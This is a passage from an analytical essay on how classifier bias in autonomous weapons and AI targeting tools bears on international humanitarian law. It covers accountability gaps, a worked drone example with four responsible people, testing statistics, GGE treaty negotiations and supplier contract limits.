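The principle of distinction leaves armies some freedom in how they define a target, but experts disagree about how much. Some think a very general target profile, such as armed men moving in a group, is hard to reconcile with the duty to judge each person's status in context. Others think the law gives armies broad discretion. According to SIPRI, this discretion ends where a criterion is unreasonable and leads to foreseeable systematic errors. If an army knew that migrant workers often use prepaid phone cards and still treated the cards as strong evidence of membership in an armed group, it would have trouble defending itself on either view.

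The law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I sets a similar presumption for objects that normally have a civilian use, such as houses and schools. Bias can keep an officer from noticing that doubt. Suppose 95 per cent of a classifier's matches are correct across a country, but only half are correct in one district. An officer who knows only the national figure may see no reason to doubt a match in that district, while one who knows the district figure should treat every match there as doubtful until other evidence supports it. If the weapon is autonomous, someone has to deal with that doubt before launch.

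A weapon may also recognise surrender only in the form its developers expected. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) argues that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or wounds may, in some circumstances, breach the ban on fighting in a way that leaves no survivors. The risk is greatest if an army uses them in swarms.

Software that overlooks people distorts the proportionality assessment by understating the expected harm to civilians. Suppose a planning tool estimates from phone signals that four civilians are near a target, when there are actually ten, six of them without phones. A commander might reasonably consider four deaths acceptable but ten excessive. His attack is not automatically unlawful, because the rule depends on what he could reasonably have expected beforehand. It therefore matters whether he should have known that few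 people on that street own phones.

SIPRI discusses this problem only for decision-support systems, because experts widely agree that people can't delegate the whole comparison to a weapon. The user of an autonomous weapon must still make the comparison before launch, and may use a decision-support system to do it. According to the ICRC, the user must ensure that every possible strike would be proportionate, wherever the weapon goes and whatever triggers it. Strikes can be assessed together only if they belong to one limited operation, such as destroying the radars of an air-defence system. A commander therefore can't usually justify a strike that kills a family by pointing to 19 others that killed no civilians.

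The duty to take precautions applies most broadly. SIPRI argues that it begins well before an attack, so developers who took all their training data from Western media could already have failed to take enough care. During use, an analyst who accepts a flawed recommendation without considering bias or checking further would breach this duty, though not necessarily the rule of distinction. The ICRC adds that armies can't use a weapon's limits as an excuse. If a crew could feasibly have chosen a weapon that gave someone time to check the target, they can't defend the attack by saying the autonomous one was too fast.

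The IHL rule that comes closest to addressing bias directly is the ban on adverse distinction, which forbids treating people worse because of race, religion, sex or similar characteristics. SIPRI reads it as also covering indirect discrimination, such as serving all prisoners the same meals when some prisoners' religion forbids that food. The rule clearly protects people in a party's power, but states have not settled whether it applies to targeting.

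If the rule does apply, the test would be whether a group fares worse than others in a similar situation because of a characteristic such as ethnicity, without a reasonable justification. Owning an old army lorry is not such a characteristic, but a weapon that kept mistaking these lorries for military trucks might fail the test if nearly all the owners belonged to one minority. SIPRI believes that even if the rule doesn't apply, the duty of constant care requires states to prevent discriminatory effects.

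Human rights law also forbids discrimination and protects the right to life. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that IHL determines whether a killing in combat is arbitrary, so human rights law may add little on a battlefield. Human rights law is much stricter about policing, including policing by soldiers. The ICRC (2026) points out that force in policing must be absolutely necessary and a last resort, and concludes that using autonomous weapons against people would probably be incompatible with this. Removing the bias would not solve the problem, because a target profile describes a kind of person, and matching it doesn't establish that someone is threatening a life.

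### Known and unknown bias

Whether a weapon with a known bias is lawful depends on where it is used. If a drone confuses old army lorries that civilians now drive with military trucks, a commander might still lawfully use it on a stretch of front line without civilian traffic. The ICRC would consider it an indiscriminate attack to launch the drone where people could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. On this view, a commander who knows about the bias and sends the drone over a road full of these lorries breaks the law, even if it happens to hit only a tank.

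IHL prohibits a weapon altogether if it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot direct it at a military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. States have not agreed how often a weapon would have to be wrong to count as indiscriminate. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks whether an error rate of 50 or 70 per cent would be enough and finds no clear answer.

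If nobody knew about the bias, SIPRI's answer depends largely on whether anyone could or should have foreseen it. An army that never tested its classifier on vehicles from the region where it planned to fight would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the bias. If no feasible test would have revealed the bias, the attack may have been lawful even though it killed civilians.

The ICRC is stricter. It argues that activating a weapon without knowing what, if anything, besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it is an indiscriminate attack, "tantamount to blind firing". Taken literally, this would rule out using almost any learned classifier near civilians, since nobody can list everything it might confuse with a target. But the ICRC also writes that a user must be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate, which is closer to SIPRI's position.

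The stricter reading usefully gives armies a reason to look for bias. If ignorance were an excuse, an army could strengthen its legal defence by testing less. SIPRI's standard avoids this problem only if courts judge an army by what it should have found out as well as what it knew.

### The responsibility gap

Even if an attack clearly broke the law, it may be hard to decide who is to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004, in an article about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007. Put together, their reasoning is roughly this:

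1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control or predict it well enough.
2. A machine that learns or makes its own choices can act in ways that neither its developers nor its users could control or predict.
3. Neither group is responsible for the harm it causes by acting in those ways.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because punishing it would make no sense.
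5. Nobody is therefore responsible for the harm.

Sparrow adds that people can fight a war justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, and concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong. Oimann's (2023) overview of the debate shows that philosophers still disagree about whether anyone can close this responsibility gap.

The second step is the weakest when the problem is a biased classifier. Sparrow had much more independent machines in mind. A classifier that wrongly flags one old army lorry in 20 is quite predictable on average, and people can know that firing on its matches will eventually kill farmers without knowing which lorry it will flag next. Anyone who measured that error rate, or easily could have, can't use the argument as an excuse.

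The most common view is that the commander is responsible for the attack. The ICRC emphasises that launching the weapon is always a human decision and that people remain accountable for judging whether it is lawful. This is convincing if the commander knew of the risk or should have known. If the army gave her misleading test results, blaming her alone seems no fairer than blaming a driver for a crash after a mechanic wrongly told him the brakes were safe.

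Under command responsibility, commanders can also be liable for crimes they fail to prevent or punish, but this doctrine applies poorly to machines. Rethinking SLIC, a project on secondary liability for international crimes, points out that the doctrine requires an underlying crime. A weapon has no intent, so if it is the "perpetrator", there may be no crime for which the commander is liable.

Developers are responsible for what they conceal or carelessly fail to test. But they may have finished their work years before the attack, with a different war in mind. Bo expects courts to ask what a developer could have foreseen, which may be impossible to answer if nobody can reconstruct why the system did what it did. She also suggests that the lawyers who carry out weapons reviews could be criminally responsible.

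The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller doubts that any of this is a special problem. A soldier who attacks a car he honestly believes is a tank commits no crime either. Heller thinks autonomous weapons would make matters worse only if they led to more such cases, and he expects them to lead to fewer.

Bo replies that making this comparison properly requires statistics on human errors, which are lacking. She also objects to treating honest mistakes as inevitable, because the word "mistake" can hide failures in the whole process. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's description of strikes in which an analyst blames pressure from the commander, the commander blames the intelligence, and everyone concludes that the civilians' deaths were not their fault. Heller is right that the gap is older than AI, but his example is a single mistake. When a weapon keeps making the same mistake, the later ones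 are harder to excuse because somebody should have noticed the problem after the first few.

### Why states are easier to hold responsible than individuals

Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". Since negligence can breach the duty to take precautions, a claim against a state can succeed without identifying anyone who intended the harm. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, accepts that some military AI makes it conceptually difficult to hold individuals responsible, and focuses on state responsibility instead.

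In practice, civilians rarely get much compensation under these rules. States usually have immunity in each other's courts and keep the evidence secret, and they owe nothing if the attack was lawful. Rebecca Crootof has proposed a system of "war torts", in which states would pay for civilian harm whether or not they had broken the law. A victim's family would not have to prove what anyone knew about a classifier, but no individual would have to answer for the death.

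A criminal court has to consider the accused person's state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), this excludes both recklessness and dolus eventualis, in which a person foresees that harm may happen and accepts the risk. The court reaffirmed this strict reading in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. A commander who aims a weapon at military trucks, knowing that it sometimes hits farmers, may therefore not be guilty of this crime.

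If a crime requires a particular consequence, such as a death, prosecutors may need to prove that the accused knew it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, worries that this could be hard to prove even against someone who used a learning weapon with criminal aims, because it is difficult to predict what such a weapon will do.

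Bias creates a related difficulty, because a small risk in each attack can become a near certainty over many attacks. If every flight of a drone has an independent 5 per cent chance of killing a civilian by mistake, the chance of at least one death in 60 flights is about 95 per cent. A general who orders all 60 can be almost sure that a civilian will die, while an officer who launches one can expect that nobody will. A prosecutor who has to prove knowledge about one attack may not be able to rely on the general's near certainty about all 60.

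Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) considers whether the crime of attacking civilians should cover dolus eventualis. That standard would better capture the guilt of someone who knowingly accepts that an AI-assisted attack may hit civilians. But Bo concludes that in most cases prosecutors could not prove even this lower standard against people working with such systems, because autonomy in targeting changes what those people understand about the risks.

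Other courts may convict more readily. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence was not. That standard would cover a commander who knew about a serious bias and ignored it, but not one who carelessly failed to ask whether the system was biased.

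The law is also unclear about people who fail to stop a wrongful attack. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* gives the example of a weapon that is programmed to attack military targets such as tanks but instead attacks a bus full of civilians. Whether failing to stop it is a crime depends partly on whether the legal system treats a failure to act like an act. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) notes that liability for failing to act seems limited to crimes defined by a result. Additional Protocol I defines unlawful attacks that way, requiring death or serious injury, whereas the Rome Statute criminalises the conduct itself.

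An operator who sees the mistake and deliberately lets the attack continue is easier to hold criminally responsible than one who trusts the machine and never notices. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, focuses more on the second operator. If she sincerely believed the target was military, she may lack the mental state that the crime requires. Automation bias could then explain both why her supervision failed and why a court acquits her. According to Bo, nobody had been prosecuted by 2025 for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled targeting system.

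### The moral crumple zone

The operator nearest to an automated system can be blamed for a failure they could not really prevent. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator absorbs blame in a way that protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Bo quotes Elish's research on aviation, which found that automated systems took over more of the flying while responsibility remained with the pilot.

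In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture.

Armies do not always treat operators this way. Military investigators blamed operators for shooting down the US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, but US Central Command disciplined nobody over the Tornado. An army also has reasons to protect its own soldiers, especially if the victims are foreign civilians. So when a biased system makes a mistake, the army may blame the operator or decide that nobody was at fault.

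### One strike and four people

Suppose an army buys a drone that attacks military trucks unless its operator stops it within 15 seconds. In tests, the drone wrongly flagged one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as military. Former army lorries made up 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles in the tests, but the drone wrongly flagged one in 20 of them. On its third flight in a farming district, it destroys one of these lorries and kills a farmer and his two passengers. Four people each knew something that could have prevented the attack.

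| Person | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Developer at a private company | The drone wrongly flags one old army lorry in 20 | Reported only the overall rate |
| Reviewing lawyer | All the tests took place in another province | Required local tests, but in an annex that never reached the commander |
| Commander | Two in five civilian vehicles in the district are old army lorries | Relied on the overall rate |
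| Operator | The drone had flagged a farm lorry on each of its two earlier flights | Stopped both attacks and told the maintenance team, but not the commander |

Each flight passes over about 50 civilian vehicles, 20 of them old army lorries. The commander expected one false match in every 20 flights, based on the overall rate, and trusted the operator to catch it. The true figure was about one per flight. On the third flight, dust hid the crates on the farmer's lorry, and the operator let the attack go ahead.

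The state very probably breached its duty to take precautions. Its officials could easily have sent the commander the annex or asked the company for error rates by vehicle type. The lawyer, the commander and the operator all worked for the state, so it could not easily defend itself by arguing that none of them had all the facts. On the ICRC's stricter view, the launch was also an indiscriminate attack, because the commander did not know which civilian vehicles could trigger the drone.

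Criminal convictions seem unlikely. None of the four wanted to kill civilians, and only the operator had a chance to look at the lorry. A court that accepts recklessness as enough for guilt might convict her if she suspected the lorry was a farmer's and let the attack continue, but probably not if she trusted the match.

An inquiry might still find her the easiest person to blame. It would have a recording of her last 15 seconds, and her two earlier interventions would seem to show that she could have stopped the attack. But she had reported the problem, and nobody had told her she would have to catch a false match on almost every flight. She should also have gone to the commander, but the others had far more time to act than she did.

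The developer deserves more blame, because she knew the overall rate hid a much higher one. So does the lawyer, who thought local tests were necessary but did not make sure anyone ran them. The commander is harder to judge. She had some reason to trust a weapon her army had approved, but she also knew the district was full of lorries that looked military, and she could have asked how the drone handled them.

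Responsibility is hard to assign here because the facts were divided among four people. This differs from the gap that Matthias and Sparrow described, because the drone behaved much as its tests predicted. If the operator had told the commander about the two false matches, and the commander had ordered a third flight without new precautions, she would have knowingly taken the risk, and the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard might support convicting her. If the developer had never tested the drone on old army lorries, nobody would have known the error rate. The blame would then fall mainly on whoever should have ordered that test, and the state would still be in breach if the test had been feasible.

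## Which safeguards against bias have been proposed, and would they restore control?

Each of the four people in the drone example knew something that could have saved the farmer and his passengers. Many of the safeguards states have discussed in Geneva are ways of finding such facts and getting them to the commander before she launches. Others limit the damage when nobody has found those facts.

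### How bias entered the negotiating text

According to Digital Watch, the GGE called in its 2023 report for operator training and for limits on a weapon's targets, duration and geographical scope. Such measures can reduce the harm a biased weapon does, but they do not require anyone to look for the bias. In 2024, Austria, Canada, Germany, Mexico and several other states submitted a working paper specifically on bias to the group.

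Robert in den Bosch's earlier drafts referred to steps to "detect, correct or mitigate" bias and mentioned AI models. His December 2025 version says "prevent and mitigate" and no longer mentions AI models. According to Acheson (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, he explained that he didn't want to exclude AI models, only to avoid limiting the clause to them. This makes sense, because a weapon with handwritten rules can have the same problem, as when the Patriot system's human-written criteria matched a descending Tornado jet.

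The change of verbs is harder to judge. Under the old wording, a state could mitigate a bias without correcting it, whereas "prevent and mitigate" covers both tasks. But the new wording leaves out detection, which a commander needs most. An army might balance its training data, add a general warning to the manual, and believe it had prevented and mitigated bias without ever measuring which people its weapon misidentifies.

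Under the December draft's clauses on unintended bias and automation bias, states "should" act "as much as possible". Neither clause mentions race, sex, disability or any other characteristic. In its statement *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots told delegates that "algorithmic bias" would describe the problem better, and warned that weapons would reproduce racism, sexism and ableism with lethal results. The campaign also said that people can reduce bias but never eliminate it. Acheson reports that some observers at a January consultation wanted a clearer link between algorithmic bias and the law, especially the rule of distinction.

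Naming groups would give testers a starting point, but it could also lead them to overlook groups that are not listed. Owners of old army lorries, for example, would not appear on any list of protected characteristics. A requirement to report error rates for every group a weapon is likely to encounter would cover them as well as the groups campaigners have in mind.

The main argument for a thinner text was about binding rules in general. Russia and the United States oppose new ones because they consider existing law sufficient, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters. On this view, a separate rule on bias adds little, since an army that ignores a known pattern of mistakes may already be breaching its duty to take precautions. Delegations also disagreed about vocabulary. In den Bosch told the September session that a paragraph on understanding these weapons contained terms that some delegations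 did not accept as agreed terms of IHL. The same objection could apply to "bias", which no rule of IHL mentions. But existing law does not specify which errors armies should measure, and a clause on bias could do that without changing what counts as an unlawful attack.

The draft's clauses on preventing and mitigating bias probably survived in some form, but this is not certain. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), urged delegates to keep them. Two days later, according to the United Nations transcript, Armenia welcomed a revised draft for retaining safeguards "concerning reliability and bias". The group adopted its report the following night. The main evidence that the bias clauses survived is that Human Rights Watch's later account of what negotiators removed includes reliability but not bias. Armenia's remark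 is weak evidence by itself, because negotiators seem to have removed the reliability safeguard within about a day of it.

### Finding the errors before launch

Sorting test results by type of vehicle would have exposed the problem with the drone that killed the farmer. The drone wrongly flagged one civilian vehicle in 1,000 overall, but one in 20 of the old army lorries, which made up 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles in the tests. In a test with 10,000 civilian vehicles, the developer could expect about ten false matches, five of them among the 100 old lorries, so she could see the pattern without running more trials. With only 2,000 vehicles, however, the test would include about 20 old lorries, and there would be a 36 per cent chance that the drone wrongly flagged none of them.

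Showing that errors are rare takes far more trials. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So *n* trials without an error support an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate, and a limit of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 such trials. If one error occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and testers need about 4,700 trials to support the same limit.

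This calculation applies to one group at a time. Testing 20 types of vehicle in three kinds of weather gives 60 combinations, and testers who are 95 per cent confident about each one are less confident about all 60 together. For a limit of 1 per cent, being 95 per cent confident about all 60 would take about 710 trials without an error in each combination instead of 300, or 42,600 altogether instead of 18,000.

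Dividing the results so finely also makes some groups look worse than they are. Suppose the true error rate is 1 per cent in all 60 combinations and testers run 300 trials in each. Chance alone would produce seven or more errors in about two of the combinations, over twice the expected three. Testers should therefore repeat the trials for a suspicious group before asking developers to retrain the classifier.

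Large differences in error rates are also much easier to detect than small ones. Fewer than 100 trials per group would usually be enough to distinguish an error rate of 2 per cent from one of 15 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing 0.1 per cent from 0.2 per cent, testers would need about 23,500 trials per group. The smaller difference can still matter. If 100,000 civilian vehicles from each group pass the weapon during a war, one group would have 100 more false matches than the other.

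These numbers don't help if the test conditions are wrong. According to the United Nations' transcript of the *6th Meeting* (2026), Mexico told the GGE that because algorithms may be biased, tests must reflect the unpredictability of real combat. It supported a reference to realistic simulations and was willing to add the ICRC's suggestion that they be representative. Stop Killer Robots was more sceptical, saying that simulations can indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave but cannot reliably test more complex ones.

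This may be too pessimistic about some tasks, since a simulator can show a classifier the same lorry in thousands of positions and kinds of light. A greater problem is that a simulation contains only what its designers thought of. If it includes only one way of surrendering, a weapon can pass every trial and still attack people who surrender in a different way. Subgroup testing can give a commander control over the errors that testers looked for, but it helps much less with groups that nobody thought to define.

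### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Even a well-tested classifier may make new errors after developers retrain it. The December draft recommended reviews only for modifications with a "significant impact". Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant", because the word might let states avoid reviews too easily.

An army may not know whether a change to a learned component is significant until it has tested the new version, since two versions with the same average score can make different mistakes. It could repeat the full set of subgroup tests after every retraining, and send the weapon back to its lawyers if the error rate for any group exceeded the limit they had approved. That would take less work than a complete legal review each time. It would still slow down an army that wanted to retrain its drones every week as the enemy changed its camouflage, so commanders would probably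 press for exceptions.

Several observers complained in January that the draft only recommended reviews, testing and training, according to Acheson. The wording on reviews seems to have become firmer in one respect. On the last afternoon, Türkiye listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those that used "must", according to the United Nations transcript. But Türkiye added that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations, and it is not itself bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. France found elements missing from the adopted report, including reviews of modified systems.

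Exports create a further gap, because a buyer may use a weapon among vehicles, buildings and people that the seller never included in its tests. Armenia regretted that the September draft did not address the responsible transfer of such technology. In den Bosch had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters, because some delegations would not accept "shall" and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. The December version of that paragraph had covered transfers, but only of weapons that cannot comply with IHL.

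A buyer could run its own local tests, but it might need to know what was in the training data to decide what to test. Türkiye opposes any duty to share such data, and sellers have understandable commercial and military reasons to keep it secret. Sellers could still give buyers a list of the places, vehicle types and weather that their own tests covered, with the error rate for each. This would reveal much less about how the weapon works.

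### What training and displays can add

The December draft also recommends understandable interfaces, and training in what a weapon can and cannot do in the circumstances where people expect to use it. These measures address failures of communication like the one in the drone example, where the developer knew the error rate for old lorries and the commander knew how many there were, but nobody combined the two facts.

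A planning display could have combined the error rates with the local traffic when the commander marked the farming district on her map. Two in five civilian vehicles there were old army lorries, so the display would have shown a false-match rate of about 2 per cent, or one in every 50 civilian vehicles, instead of the 0.1 per cent she had read. If nobody had tested the drone on one of the common local vehicles, the display could have shown that and required a senior officer's approval to launch.

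Stop Killer Robots asked states to discuss where automation bias would arise in the use of autonomous weapons. A commander may place too much trust in a figure like 2 per cent when the software that produced it relies on an old traffic survey or on tests of an earlier version. Training could teach her to check the date and origin of the figures, but even an excellent display can only show errors that somebody has measured. If the weapon lets an operator intervene, she also needs independent evidence and authority to make a review effective.

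Training also goes out of date. Some of the observers in January wanted the text to require new training and technical support when AI systems change. This is particularly important for experienced operators. If an update makes a drone confuse military trucks with fire engines, an operator who has spent a year watching for mistakes with farm lorries may not notice the new error.

### Limits that work without knowing the bias

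Limits on area, time and number of engagements are useful partly because they work even if nobody has found the bias. A drone limited to two engagements cannot wrongly destroy more than two vehicles, whether its error rate is 1 or 50 per cent. Halving the search area also roughly halves the expected number of mistakes, provided civilians are spread fairly evenly.

But these limits do not change which group is at greater risk. If a weapon is 12 times as likely to mistake one group's vehicles for military ones as another's, a smaller search area with the same mix of traffic leaves that ratio unchanged. A limit on each drone can also give a false sense of safety. If an army launches 500 drones limited to two engagements each, they could still attack 1,000 vehicles, and copies of the same classifier would tend to make the same mistakes. To work, a limit has to cover the whole operation as well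 as each weapon.

A commander can use limits much more precisely if she knows about the bias. She might exclude the farming district, or allow flights only during a curfew when no farm lorries are on the road. If she does not know about the bias, limits let her control the scale of the harm but not which civilians suffer it.

### Noticing errors after deployment

Monitoring can reveal problems nobody thought of during testing. On its first two flights, the drone flagged a farm lorry each time. If false matches had been as rare as the commander believed, about one in 20 flights, the chance of seeing one on both flights would have been roughly 1 in 400. The two reports were strong evidence that the figure she relied on was wrong for that district, but the operator sent them to the maintenance team. An army could make it a rule to suspend further flights after two false matches in the same area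 until someone investigates.

The December draft requires states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of IHL. These mechanisms could miss much of the evidence of bias, because there may be no violation when an operator stops a wrong attack in time or when someone makes an honest mistake. To find a bias, armies would have to record every match, including those that operators rejected, along with the place, object type and software version.

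They would also have to find out what the weapon hit. This is difficult when a munition loses contact before it strikes, and impossible if the army assumes that everyone it kills is a fighter.

Monitoring works slowly when errors are rare and nobody can stop an attack. Suppose an update raises the rate of false matches from one to three per 1,000 civilian vehicles. After 1,000 vehicles, the army might have wrongly attacked three, but there would have been an 8 per cent chance of at least three mistakes even without the update. Investigators who wanted clearer evidence would have to wait for more deaths, so monitoring can restore some control only over later attacks.

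### Taking people out of the target profile

The ICRC proposes to remove the hardest judgements. In its August 2026 working paper, it asked states to prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and those whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the treaty that bans such mines. A second proposal would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

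The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using autonomous weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violating international humanitarian law. It also worries that states and armed groups could acquire or modify such weapons and use them for repression, crime or terrorism. There may still be time to prevent this. Activists quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widely used.

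A ban on targeting people would leave much less room for bias. Developers would no longer need proxies for combatant status, and a weapon would not have to recognise every way a person might surrender. The ban would also cover a drone that attacks people carrying rifle-shaped objects, at least if states read "otherwise represents" as the ICRC presumably intends. The restriction to military objectives by nature would also remove the need to judge such things as whether a house is serving as a headquarters or a civilian bus is carrying soldiers.

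Stop Killer Robots argues that a ban on anti-personnel weapons would remove the possibility of biased automated killing. That claim is too strong, because weapons aimed at vehicles also kill the people in them. An army truck is generally a military objective by nature, so the drone in the earlier example would comply with both ICRC proposals and could still misclassify the farmer's lorry as an army truck. The proposals limit which targets people may assign to a weapon, but they don't prevent its classifier from misidentifying something else as one of those targets. They also don't cover decision-support systems, so an army could still use software like Lavender to recommend people for attack.

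These proposals would make the remaining problem easier to manage. Testers can collect thousands of images of tanks and civilian lorries, and most tanks look the same regardless of their crews' age or emotional state. An army can also use such weapons in places with few civilian vehicles. Commanders would then have a much better chance of knowing the relevant error rates before launch.

States that reject new restrictions do so mainly on broad grounds, such as Russia's claim that LAWS could reduce harm in war. Since soldiers are generally lawful targets, one can argue that the law should keep forbidding attacks on civilians and the wounded without banning a whole type of weapon. A machine that recognised infantry accurately might kill fewer civilians than artillery fired into the same area.

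The restriction to objectives by nature would hardly affect a navy that wants to stop missiles, but it would greatly limit an army whose enemy fights from pickups and houses. Such an army could still use weapons under more direct human control, though jamming might make those unreliable. The case against the restriction is strongest for a stretch of front line with only soldiers on it. Even there, a weapon would have to recognise the wounded and those surrendering, and nobody has published evidence that one can do this reliably.

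Supporters of these provisions were willing to wait for them. The ICRC called the July draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations even though it contained neither, and Human Rights Watch said that a prohibition on targeting people could come later. States can raise both provisions under the GGE's new two-year mandate, but any state can still block them.

### Can a supplier set the limits?

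Companies can also try to restrict how armed forces use their products, as Anthropic did when it asked the Pentagon to rule out using its AI in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the AI for any purpose it considered lawful.

There is a reasonable argument for letting suppliers set such limits. A developer may know about failures that an army has not discovered, and has a direct reason to stop customers from using a model for tasks it cannot do reliably. A contract can also take effect long before 128 states agree on a treaty. If developers could never refuse a use, the developer in the drone example could only warn the army about old lorries, and the army might not read the warning.

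The Pentagon's position also has some merit. Governments answer to voters and are responsible under international law for what their forces do, while a company's managers are not accountable to the public in the same way. A general planning a defence would not want to find that a supplier had changed its terms. But requiring that a weapon be used lawfully protects civilians only if the army has tested the weapon well enough to know whether a particular use is lawful. An official could sincerely consider an attack lawful because nobody had told him about the error rate in one district.

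A contract clause against fully autonomous weapons would leave much of the bias in place. The supplier's model could still help rank targets for a human to approve, and a reviewer with 20 seconds to decide might pass on its errors. The customer could also buy a model from another supplier. Unless the contract defined "fully autonomous" carefully, the two sides might disagree about whether the clause covered a drone that selects its own target only after losing its communications link.

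Contracts could deal with bias more directly. A SIPRI briefing in March treated procurement as the stage at which armies specify how people will interact with a system and carry out legal reviews, according to the meeting page of UNODA (2026), the United Nations' disarmament office. An army could use that stage to require the supplier to provide error rates for each relevant group and place, with new results after every update, and to report any serious bias it later finds. If the army in the drone example had written these terms into its contract, the developer would have had to disclose the error rate for old lorries, and the commander might have received it before the first flight.
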